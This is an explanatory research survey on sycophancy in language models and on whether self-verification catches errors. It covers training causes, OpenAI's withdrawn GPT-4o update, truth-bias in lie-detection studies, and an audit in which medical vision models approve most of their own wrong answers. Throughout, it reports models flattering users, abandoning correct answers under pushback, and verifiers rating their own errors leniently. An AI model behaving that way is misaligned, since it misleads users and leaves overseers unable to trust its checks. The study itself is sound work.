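# Sycophancy when language models judge their own answers, and whether self-verification corrects or inherits bias

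## What does it mean for a model to judge its own answers, and where can sycophancy enter?

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy. In self-verification, a model judges whether its own answer is right. Developers increasingly use self-verification to catch errors. Sycophancy can cause errors in the answer, and it can also affect the check.

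A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. It writes by picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Developers turn a language model into a chat assistant in stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's own procedure. OpenAI starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on ideal responses written by people or other models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely.

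Some of those signals come from people. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Crowd-workers compare responses to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. A preference model learns to predict their choices, and its scores then guide the assistant's training. If the crowd-workers favour responses that agree with the user, the preference model can learn to score agreement highly, and the assistant can then learn to agree with users more often.

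### Models as judges

A language model can grade an answer when given the question, the proposed answer and an instruction to reply "correct" or "incorrect". Developers use such judges to score more output than human graders could read. They also use them to filter answers, as in rejection sampling, where one model (the generator) keeps answering a question until another (the verifier) accepts an answer. Other systems return the verdict to the generator as feedback for its next attempt.

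In self-verification, the same model generates an answer and checks it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from verification within a family, such as a large Llama 3 model checking a small one, and from cross-family verification, where the verifier comes from a different family.

The case for self-verification is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, give the example of an equation that takes many steps to solve, while checking a proposed solution may take only one substitution. But they point out that to check an answer about a medical scan, a model may have to find the same abnormality in the same image again, this time with a plausible answer already in front of it.

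In their experiment, a model answers a question about an image, and the researchers keep that answer fixed. They then show the same model the image, the question and the answer in a new conversation, without the exchange that produced the answer, and ask it to judge the answer. The model does not see the reference answer, which the researchers use only to score its verdict afterwards.

### One exchange and three ways to bend the verdict

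Sharma and colleagues report an exchange in which GPT-4 correctly names China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user doubts this, the model apologises and changes its answer to India. Suppose instead that the user starts with the mistake, writing that India was surely the largest producer and asking for confirmation, and the model answers "India". The user, or a program that will pass the answer on, then asks the model whether this is right. The correct verdict is no, but the model could answer yes for three different reasons.

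One way sycophancy can enter is through deference to the user, whose opinion is still in the conversation when the model judges its answer. Sharma and colleagues found that when a user suggested a wrong answer, even while professing to be unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. Deference can lead a model to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. If the model had said "China", the same user's doubt would have pushed it to reject a right answer. Early assistants often capitulated, meaning they changed an answer after a challenge that brought no new evidence. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

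Bias can also enter without a user. India grows a lot of rice, so the statement is plausible, and a model that tends to judge statements true may accept it regardless of who wrote it. Truth-bias measures this tendency as the share of all statements that a model judges true, whether or not they are. If half the statements in a set are true, a truth-bias above 50% shows that the model has this tendency.

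The remaining route is leniency towards the model's own output, and the literature has several names for its forms:

- Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs above those of others.
- Own-error dependence is a verifier's greater readiness to accept a wrong answer when it produced that answer itself. It can arise with no label of authorship in sight, for instance because the gap in knowledge that produced "India" is still there at the check.
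- Self-attribution bias is a more favourable verdict on the same content when the conversation presents it as the model's own, an effect that *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) documents for models that monitor actions.

Nobody can tell from a single approval which route the model took, so experimenters change one thing at a time. They delete the user's opinion and see whether the verdict changes, or they replace the model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They can also move the same words from the assistant's turn to the user's. If the model still approves wrong answers after all of these changes, the remaining explanations are a general readiness to accept answers or an inability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

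A fresh context removes the user's opinion and any sign that the model wrote the answer, but it leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. It also cannot undo the opinion's effect on the original answer, so the verifier receives "India" and has to recognise the error on its own. It has a fair chance of doing so if the model would have said "China" in response to a neutral question, but a much poorer one if the model would have said "India" anyway.

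### Four outcomes, and why accuracy misleads

A verifier can make two kinds of error. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of right answers it rejects. Lie detection researchers have their own names for the complements of these two rates. Deception accuracy is the share of deceptive statements judged deceptive, and truth accuracy is the share of truthful statements judged truthful. A verifier with a deception accuracy of 30% has, in effect, a false acceptance rate of 70%.

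Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, mixes these together. Suppose a generator produces 100 answers, 80 of them right, and three verifiers check them.

| | Approves everything | Lenient | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 | 77 | 64 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 15 | 4 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 5 | 16 |
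| Overall accuracy | 80% | 82% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate | 100% | 75% | 20% |
| Accuracy of the accepted answers | 80% | 83.7% | 94.1% |
| Verifier gain | 0 points | 3.7 points | 14.1 points |

The verifier that approves everything scores 80% without examining any answers. The selective verifier scores the same, although it stops 16 of the 20 errors. The lenient verifier scores higher than both while letting 15 errors through. Its rates are plausible because they follow those in *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a study of programming feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students, where model judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones.

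The last row of the table is a measure from Lu and colleagues. Verifier gain is the accuracy of the answers that a verifier accepts, minus the generator's accuracy without it. Write *a* for the generator's accuracy, *t* for the share of right answers accepted and *f* for the false acceptance rate. Then

gain = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*) − *a*.

For any generator that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, verifier gain is above zero exactly when *t* is larger than *f*. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often adds nothing, whether it accepts every answer or chooses at random. Verifier gain is also the limit that the improvement from rejection sampling approaches as the number of attempts grows. Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 pairs of generator and verifier with up to ten attempts per question, and it predicted the real improvement better at ten attempts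 than at three. It does not account for the 16 correct answers that the selective verifier rejects or the expense of the extra attempts.

### Where the concern came from

*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "sycophancy" to the Greek for "fig" and "to reveal", and to Athenian rules on fig exports, under which it came to describe people who profited from false accusations. The later sense of insincere flattery also assumes a flatterer with something to gain. Most researchers who study sycophancy in language models drop that assumption and study only the pattern in the output.

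In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues measured sycophancy by opening prompts with a short biography of the user, such as a doctoral candidate in computer science at MIT, and checking whether the model's answers on politics or philosophy moved towards that person's likely views. Sharma and colleagues then tested five assistants in commercial or public use on more open-ended tasks. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and they repeated a user's misattribution of a poem that they could attribute correctly when asked directly. Sharma and colleagues also found, in 15,000 human comparisons of responses, that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred.

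That finding made human feedback the leading suspected cause of sycophancy, but later work complicates that explanation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded responses in three large preference datasets. The more agreeable response was preferred only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, followed 13 versions of open models through the stages of training. Every base model already deferred to a claim in the prompt. Giving in to a user's objection was largely absent from base models but appeared in every version with later training. So human feedback, or something else in the later stages,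 probably explains why models give in to objections better than it explains why they defer to claims in the prompt.

Sycophancy came to public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". In a longer account a few days later, the company admitted that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

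OpenAI attributed the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together the adjustments weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The failed checks matter more here than the failed training. Before release, the automated evaluations looked good and a small user trial went well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the evaluation and trial results. Trials of this kind use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, so part of the check depended on the same kind of approval that the training had just begun to reward, and such a check will tend to miss sycophancy.

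### How researchers use the word

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and classifies the behaviours in them by what the response favours and how openly it does so. A response can favour the user's position (a verifiable claim or a subjective opinion) or the user as a person (their traits or their emotions). It can do this explicitly, as in open agreement or praise, or implicitly, through framing, omission or tone. Together these distinctions give eight categories, and a paper can fall into several.

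| | Verifiable position | Subjective position | Personal traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 papers | 30 papers | 12 papers | 11 papers |
| Implicit | 11 papers | 16 papers | 1 paper | 5 papers |

Most of the evidence therefore concerns open agreement with claims and opinions, and it may not apply to the other cells. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures social validation in advice.

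They also surveyed 106 researchers, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The researchers agreed far less when they rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, where 1 is perfect agreement, although the average over all 106 was very reliable, at 0.960. Changing from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback had the highest mean rating, 2.13. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, but language that merely conveys deference scored 0.21, close to neutral.

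All eight cells concern the user, so none covers a model that is lenient towards its own work. A general readiness to believe fits badly too, yet the review classifies *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025), by Barkett, Long and Thakur, as explicit agreement with verifiable positions. By the review's own summary, that paper measured sycophancy as a gap between truth accuracy and deception accuracy on hotel reviews. *Beyond Consensus* calls its judges' failure to reject bad outputs "agreeableness bias", a label that Batzner and colleagues recommend for sycophancy studies that don't measure how people perceive the behaviour.

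*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test. Under this test, a response is sycophantic only if the user has given some cue (a belief, a preference, a challenge), the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift compromises truthfulness, scrutiny or appropriate correction. Agreeing with a user who is right is therefore not sycophantic, and neither is changing an answer because of new evidence.

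From here on, "sycophancy" is used only in this narrower sense, which always involves a user. Approving a wrong answer with no user's opinion in view counts as truth-bias, or falls under one of the names for leniency towards a model's own output, depending on what the experiment varied. In the rice example, if the model says "India" to please the user and later approves "India" in a fresh context, only the answer is sycophantic, and the approval needs one of the other names.

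## Why do models recognise true statements better than false ones?

To isolate truth-bias, researchers ask models to judge other people's statements, using prompts that omit the user's opinion. In these experiments, many models recognise truthful statements far more often than deceptive ones.

People show a milder version of the same pattern. Communication researcher Timothy Levine explains it with truth-default theory, in which people presume that others are honest until something makes them suspicious. The presumption usually serves them well because most communication is honest. David Markowitz, who has tested the theory on language models, said in his university's news service, MSUToday (2025), that constant doubt would also take effort and strain relationships. In *Automated Trust* (2026), Levine applies the theory to misinformation and automated fact-checking.

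*Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) provides the earliest baseline, with nearly 1,000 judgements from people and three chatbots (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard). The people were right 50% to 53% of the time, depending on the prompt, and judged 59% to 64% of the statements truthful. The chatbots judged 67% to 99% truthful. GPT-4 did not raise the question of honesty when the prompt left it out.

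### Eight models and 200 hotel reviews

Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, ran a larger test on newer models. They used a public collection of 1,600 hotel reviews, half genuine and half fabricated, and drew 100 of each, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Eight models judged all 200 reviews under each of three prompts, for a total of 4,800 judgements.

- The neutral prompt asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth.
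- The veracity prompt warned that the text "might be deceptive or truthful" and asked which it was.
- The base-rate prompt stated, correctly, that half of the texts were deceptive.

Six of the models formed three pairs, each from a single company. Each pair had one reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, and one model not trained to do this. The other two models were OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each cell below gives truth-bias, truth accuracy and deception accuracy as percentages, in that order.

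| | Neutral prompt | Veracity prompt | Base-rate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 57.5 / 75 / 59 | 49.5 / 74 / 75 | 56.5 / 74 / 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5 / 99 / 10 | 93 / 98 / 12 | 85 / 97 / 27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 66.5 / 86 / 53 | 29 / 39 / 80 | 39 / 52 / 74 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5 / 92 / 33 | 65.5 / 74 / 43 | 55.5 / 61 / 50 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 92.5 / 95 / 10 | 69 / 80 / 42 | 74.5 / 81 / 32 |
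| DeepSeek V3 | 60 / 64 / 44 | 53.5 / 54 / 47 | 52.5 / 55 / 50 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 94 / 96 / 7 | 95 / 98 / 8 | 76.5 / 85 / 32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53 / 58 / 52 | 51.5 / 53 / 50 | 21.5 / 22 / 79 |
| Markowitz and Hancock's chatbots | 99.4 / 99.8 / 1.1 | 97.2 / 98.8 / 4.5 | 66.7 / 78 / 44.7 |
| Markowitz and Hancock's human judges | 63.9 / 66.5 / 38.7 | – | 59.3 / 59.4 / 40.7 |

The last two rows offer only a loose comparison, because Markowitz and Hancock's statements were not all hotel reviews.

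GPT-4.1 had the strongest truth-bias overall. Across the three prompts, it recognised 98% of the genuine reviews and about 16% of the fabricated ones. R1's truth-bias was nearly as strong under the neutral prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite bias when the prompt mentioned deception, calling 61 of the 100 genuine reviews deceptive. V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had a truth-bias near 50% under the neutral and veracity prompts, but they were right only 50.5% to 55% of the time, so a balanced truth-bias does not imply accuracy.

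The paired reasoning models had an average truth-bias of 59.3%, against 71.0% for their non-reasoning partners. Barkett and colleagues suggest that the intermediate steps interrupt a default tendency to judge statements true, but stress that they found only a correlation. In the DeepSeek pair, however, the reasoning model was more truth-biased under every prompt, and o4-mini, which the averages leave out, was about as truth-biased as GPT-4.1 under the neutral and veracity prompts. Barkett and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models remain more truth-biased than people holds under the neutral prompt (an average of 72% for the three paired models, against 64% for people) but not under the base-rate prompt (57% against 59%).

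Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, retested the six paired models on 200 reviews from the same collection before adding user pressure. Without pressure, each model's truth-bias was within 1.5 percentage points of its result under the veracity prompt, so the differences between models look stable for this task and this kind of prompt.

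### One asymmetry under two names

Write *T* for truth accuracy and *D* for deception accuracy, so that 1 − *D* is the false acceptance rate. If half the statements are truthful, then

accuracy = (*T* + *D*) / 2

truth-bias = (*T* + 1 − *D*) / 2.

Under the veracity prompt, o3 recognised 74% of genuine reviews and 75% of fabricated ones, which gives an accuracy of 74.5% and a truth-bias of 49.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised 74% and 43%, which gives an accuracy of 58.5% and a truth-bias of 65.5%. These accuracy and truth-bias figures match those that Barkett and colleagues report. Because the two models recognised genuine reviews equally often, the difference in accuracy came entirely from the fabricated ones.

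Rearranging the second formula gives *T* − *D* = 2 × truth-bias − 1. On a balanced set, a model therefore recognises truthful statements better than deceptive ones exactly when its truth-bias is above 50%. GPT-4.1's truth-bias of 94.5% under the neutral prompt implies a gap of 89 percentage points between its two accuracies. Because the gap follows arithmetically from the truth-bias, it is not separate evidence about the cause.

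Accuracy also depends on the share of statements that are truthful. If that share is *p*, accuracy is *pT* + (1 − *p*)*D*. If nine in ten statements were truthful, a judge with GPT-4.1's rates under the neutral prompt would be right about 90% of the time, and one with o3's rates about 73%. A strong tendency to believe statements can be a sensible policy where lies are rare, as truth-default theory holds for people, and still fail badly on a test where half the statements are lies.

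### Discrimination and threshold

A judge can miss lies because it cannot tell them from truths, or because it needs very little evidence to call a statement truthful. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. In this theory, each statement gives the judge some amount of evidence for honesty, and the judge says "truthful" whenever that evidence exceeds a threshold. Truthful statements give more evidence on average, but the distributions for truths and lies overlap.

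Discrimination, written *d*′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in units of their spread:

*d*′ = *z*(*T*) − *z*(1 − *D*).

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge that cannot tell truths from lies has a *d*′ of zero. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions to act, also gives the usual formula for the threshold:

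*c* = −½[*z*(*T*) + *z*(1 − *D*)].

Here a *c* of zero puts the threshold midway between the two distributions, and a negative *c* means the judge leans towards "truthful". The formulas give these values for Barkett and colleagues' rates.

| | Neutral: *d*′ | Neutral: *c* | Veracity: *d*′ | Veracity: *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.90 | −0.22 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.97 | −0.92 | 0.47 | −0.41 |
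| GPT-4.1 | 1.04 | −1.80 | 0.88 | −1.61 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.16 | −0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.36 | −1.46 | 0.64 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.21 | −0.25 | 0.03 | −0.09 |

Under the neutral prompt, o3 and Haiku distinguish true statements from false ones about equally well, although o3 caught 59 fabrications and Haiku only 33. They differ mainly in their threshold for calling a statement false. GPT-4.1 caught only ten, but its *d*′ is at least as high as o3's. Under the veracity prompt, however, o3 discriminates much better than Haiku. R1 and V3 discriminate poorly under the neutral prompt, but V3's threshold is close to the middle, so it both accepts false statements and rejects true ones.

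Each rate is based on only 100 reviews, so a rate near one half has a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points. Under the neutral prompt, the margin for *d*′ is about 0.4 for o3 and Haiku. It is about 0.8 for GPT-4.1 because *z* changes steeply near 100%. If GPT-4.1 had rejected one more genuine review, its *d*′ would have fallen from 1.04 to 0.77. The gap between o3 and Haiku under the veracity prompt is too large to attribute to chance, but chance could explain the change in either model's *d*′ between the prompts.

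The formula for *d*′ also assumes that both distributions have the same spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives a version that allows the spreads to differ. This version requires observing the judge at several thresholds, for example through confidence ratings, so a single set of yes-or-no verdicts is not enough.

When such a judge serves as a filter, its threshold can matter as much as its ability to discriminate. If half of the incoming reviews are genuine, 52.4% of those GPT-4.1 accepts under the neutral prompt would be genuine, a verifier gain of 2.4 points. For o3, the share would be 64.7%, although its *d*′ is slightly lower. If the equal-spread assumption holds, moving GPT-4.1's threshold to the midpoint would raise its accuracy from 54.5% to about 70%.

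The base-rate prompt partly corrected the threshold. GPT-4.1 caught 27 fabrications instead of 10 and wrongly rejected only two more genuine reviews. The same prompt made GPT-3.5 Turbo reject far more reviews, but that model could barely distinguish genuine reviews from fabricated ones, so it rejected both at nearly the same rate and its accuracy fell from 55% to 50.5%.

### Are there cues to find?

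Low discrimination may come from the texts rather than the models. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) argue that earlier successes in detecting deception from text depended largely on quirks in how researchers collected the data. They define a text as deceptive when it contradicts its author's beliefs, whether or not it is factually correct. To apply this definition, they asked people to argue for given statements and to report their own beliefs. They built a German collection this way, along with a revised version of it and an English one.

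The usual linguistic signs of deception, such as fewer first-person pronouns or less sensory detail, had almost no correlation with deception in any of the three collections. Models that did well on older datasets performed near chance on these collections. The language models, including the larger ones, classified most texts as truthful. Their explanations often cited factual correctness or a stated personal opinion as a sign of honesty, although people can be honestly mistaken or argue dishonestly for a true claim.

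The hotel reviews, by contrast, do contain usable cues. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) tested models on the full collection. GPT-4o reached 74.5% accuracy when the prompt included similar reviews with their correct labels. A small Llama 3.1 model trained on part of the collection reached 92.25% on the rest. Barkett and colleagues' models, which received no examples, therefore missed differences that a model can learn.

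But those differences may have little to do with lying. The genuine reviews came from sites such as TripAdvisor and Yelp, while paid participants wrote the fabricated ones on request. Miah and colleagues found that fabricated reviews resemble one another. Of the ten reviews most similar to a fabricated one, about seven were also fabricated. A trained model can use that resemblance to identify fabricated reviews without learning anything that would help it recognise a lie elsewhere.

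Miah and colleagues also examined 86 cases in which Llama 3.1 cited specific detail, or the lack of it, as its reason. The model labelled all 67 reviews that lacked detail deceptive, but 13 of them were genuine. It labelled the 19 detailed reviews truthful, but 7 of them were fabricated. The cue helped, but it can mislead the model when a fabricated review contains vivid details or a genuine one is brief.

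A shortage of cues explains why a judge makes many mistakes, but not why GPT-4.1 made most of its mistakes by approving deceptive reviews. A judge with no cues could just as well call every review deceptive.

### When models call people liars

Some models do recognise true statements better than false ones. *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*, from Neuroscience News, reports 12 experiments that Markowitz and Levine published in the *Journal of Communication* in 2025. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, often assigned a persona, judged whether people in recordings were telling the truth. When the speakers described their feelings about friends, the model judged 71.7% of the statements truthful and was right 57.7% of the time. But when interviewers questioned people about cheating, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying.

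In one experiment, the model recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. Those rates give a *d*′ of about 0.2, so it scored well on lies almost entirely because it labelled most statements as lies. A model with this bias is least accurate when most people are honest. On one set of interviews, which human judges had classified with more than 70% accuracy, Gemini's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic.

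In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) found the same dependence on content in newer models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, along with the older GPT-4o and Llama 3, on 700 statements from five datasets, including 200 of the hotel reviews. Each system prompt set out the principles of one of seven theories of deception. In half of the runs, the model also received passages from that theory's literature, but these did not significantly change accuracy.

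The choice of theory changed the threshold far more than accuracy. Over all five datasets, accuracy ranged from 50.9% to 58.8% between theories, while truth-bias ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. On the hotel reviews, without the extra passages, the prompt built on truth-default theory led the models to judge 98.1% of reviews truthful and to identify 3.5% of the fabrications. With another prompt, which treated detail and complications in a story as signs of honesty, the models recognised 71.0% of genuine and 70.2% of fabricated reviews. Yet *d*′ for these reviews stayed between about 0.9 and 1.3 under all seven prompts. That range is rough because the published rates pool four models whose thresholds may differ.

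The same models tended to judge statements false when they read interviews in which students denied cheating at a trivia game. In the non-interactive version of those interviews, truth-bias was below 40% under five of the seven prompts without extra passages. With one of these prompts, based on Paul Ekman's theory that liars leak their emotions, the models correctly identified 76.4% of lies and 25.0% of truths, so they barely distinguished between the two.

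Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most truth-biased of the four models overall, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had leaned towards disbelief under two of Barkett and colleagues' prompts. The prompts and the mix of statements differ too much to call that a trend. Every condition in the experiment contained a theory, so it does not show how the newer models judge reviews without one.

Reasoning can also move the threshold. Velutharambath and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step replaced their truth-bias with a bias towards calling texts deceptive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results fit this finding better than they fit the idea that reasoning simply corrects credulity.

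### Is the lean towards belief sycophancy?

Barkett and colleagues describe high accuracy on true statements paired with low accuracy on deceptive ones as sycophantic. In their view, models such as GPT-4.1, o4-mini and R1 favour affirming apparent truths over evaluating statements critically. They compare the danger to that of the GPT-4o update OpenAI withdrew. Elsewhere, they say more cautiously that truth-bias and sycophancy are potentially related.

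Their experiment cannot establish that link, because the user neither wrote the reviews nor states an opinion about them, so the model has no user's view to agree with. The closest thing to a user cue is the veracity prompt's warning that the text might be deceptive, which should make a deferential model judge more texts deceptive. With that warning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's truth-bias did fall from 66.5% to 29%, and R1's fell from 92.5% to 69%. But GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which had the highest truth-bias under the neutral prompt, hardly changed. A general tendency to please also wouldn't explain why models judge so many interviewees to be lying.

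Sycophancy could still contribute indirectly, if training that rewards agreement with users also makes a model more likely to accept statements in general. Researchers can test this by comparing base models with the assistants built from them. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, made such comparisons for open models and found that the later training had only small effects on judgements of hotel reviews. He calls this part of his results less conclusive, and he did not test the models that Barkett and colleagues used, so an indirect effect remains possible but has little support.

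A learned expectation of honesty is a more plausible explanation. Markowitz and Hancock suggest that models acquired their truth-bias from the human writing in their initial training data. If most of that writing is sincere, a model could learn to treat statements as true by default, but as suspect in a transcript about cheating. This would explain why the direction of the bias changes with the content, although nobody has yet traced it to the training data.

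Expectation cannot be the whole explanation either, because GPT-4.1 still judged 85% of the reviews truthful after being told in the prompt that half were deceptive. Models can also adjust their answers too much in response to such information, as most of the assistants did when Laubrock gave models a base rate for whether a person or an AI had written a text.

### From lies to false answers

Verifying an answer is a different task from judging hotel reviews. A model can compare "India was the largest producer of rice" with what it knows, but it cannot find out whether a stranger stayed at a hotel. An answer can also be false without being a lie. Results on the reviews are therefore little evidence of how well a model can discriminate between right and wrong answers, although a verifier's threshold can be biased in the same direction. The judges of programming feedback in *Beyond Consensus*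 accepted most good outputs and most bad ones. Their rates correspond to a *d*′ of about 1.1, close to GPT-4.1's on the reviews.

Part of the asymmetry for factual statements may come from how models represent them internally. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) examined the internal states of 16 open models and found that the models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. The study does not show that this difference causes models to judge lies as true.

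Laubrock's work on factual statements suggests another way self-verification could fail. He trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to tell true statements from false ones, including negated ones. The probes were almost perfectly accurate in every model, yet several base models answered poorly when asked about the negated statements. Later training largely fixed those answers. In such cases the model has the information it needs but makes the error while producing its answer, so a verifier could approve a false answer that its own internal states mark as false. Measuring how often models approve their own wrong answers requires a separate test, using answers that researchers already know to be right or wrong.

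## How often do models approve their own wrong answers?

Jin and colleagues ran such a test in an audit called VeriMap, using six vision-language models whose weights anyone can download. Three are general models (Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Phi-4-Multimodal) and three specialise in medicine (MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B). Using images from five medical datasets, each model answered questions such as what kind of scan an image is, which organ it shows or which disease it suggests.

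The same model then judged each frozen answer in a fresh context. It was prompted to act as a medical imaging verification expert and return a verdict, a confidence level and a brief explanation. Because a right answer can be worded in many ways, a separate judge, given only text, compared each answer with the reference answer. A human expert checked 100 of this judge's labels and agreed with 98.

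On average, the verifiers accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. They gave the wrong verdict on 48.5% of all answers. The false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate in 27 of the 30 pairings of six models with five datasets. The direction of the errors was similar for all seven question types in the audit.

The models differed widely. Jin and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. The share of right answers accepted in the table below is calculated from their figures.

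| Model checking its own answers | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 46.4% | 64.0% | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 56.5% | 70.3% | 13.8 |
| Lingshu | 66.8% | 80.2% | 13.4 |
| MedGemma | 77.4% | 83.1% | 5.8 |
| Gemma-4 | 86.9% | 93.3% | 6.4 |
| HuatuoGPT | 91.9% | 97.2% | 5.3 |
| Average | 71.0% | 81.4% | 10.4 |

HuatuoGPT approved nearly everything. Phi-4 let through the fewest wrong answers, but it also rejected more than a third of the right ones.

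Besides having a lenient threshold, the models are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average rates correspond to a *d*′ of about 0.3, whereas GPT-4.1 had a *d*′ of about 1.0 on hotel reviews under the neutral prompt. Even with an ideal threshold, a verifier with a *d*′ of 0.3 would be right only about 57% of the time on a balanced set, slightly better than the 55% these models achieved. Using them as filters would also help little. The models' average accuracy was 41% in a sample of 6,000 answers, and at the average acceptance rates, about 45% of the accepted answers would be right.

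Jin and colleagues also tested whether Phi-4, the strictest of the six, would accept two conflicting answers to one question. They paired each of 255 answers that Phi-4 had accepted with a different answer it had given when it solved the question again without seeing the first. They then replaced the first answer with the second and asked Phi-4 to judge it. Phi-4 accepted both answers in 187 pairs (73.3%), including 63 of the 68 pairs in which one answer was "yes" and the other "no". The sample contains only questions on which Phi-4 had already accepted an answer, so it doesn't measure how often the model accepts answers in general, but it does show that acceptance often gave no information about which of two answers was right.

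### Lenient towards every error, or only its own?

A model that accepts 92% of its own wrong answers might accept other models' wrong answers just as often. To test this, Jin and colleagues had all six verifiers judge each of the 20,394 wrong answers from all six generators, without showing which model wrote them. This produced 122,364 verdicts, in which any acceptance was a mistake.

Raw acceptance rates cannot show whether a model favors its own errors, because one model's errors may be more convincing than another's to every verifier. Jin and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates several influences on a yes-or-no outcome at once. It includes terms for each verifier's general readiness to accept errors, how acceptable each generator's errors are, and the dataset. It also allows for differences between individual questions and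 answers, and for some questions being harder for one verifier than for another. A final term for each verifier measures how much more readily it accepts errors in its own answers after accounting for these other influences.

The regression measures that extra acceptance as an odds ratio. Suppose a verifier accepts 50 of 100 errors by other models and 75 of 100 errors of its own. The odds of acceptance are the number accepted divided by the number rejected. They are 50/50 = 1 for the other models' errors and 75/25 = 3 for its own, so the odds ratio is 3, although the verifier accepts its own errors only 1.5 times as often.

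All six verifiers had an odds ratio well above 1, from 2.32 for Lingshu to 8.53 for MedGemma, and chance is very unlikely to explain any of these ratios. How many more errors a verifier accepts when they are its own also depends on how often it accepts other models' errors. If it accepts half of those, the lowest and highest ratios would mean accepting 70% and 90% of its own. If it accepts 90%, they would mean 95% and 99%.

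A second experiment measured this effect in percentage points and tested whether it occurs only with wrong answers. All six verifiers judged 1,200 answers, half right and half wrong, again without knowing which model wrote them. The last two columns below show how much more often each verifier accepted its own answers than other models' answers, after adjustment for the same kinds of differences.

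| Verifier | Odds ratio for own errors (95% interval) | Own wrong answers, extra points | Own right answers, extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| Phi-4 | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| HuatuoGPT | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 18.1 | 8.1 |
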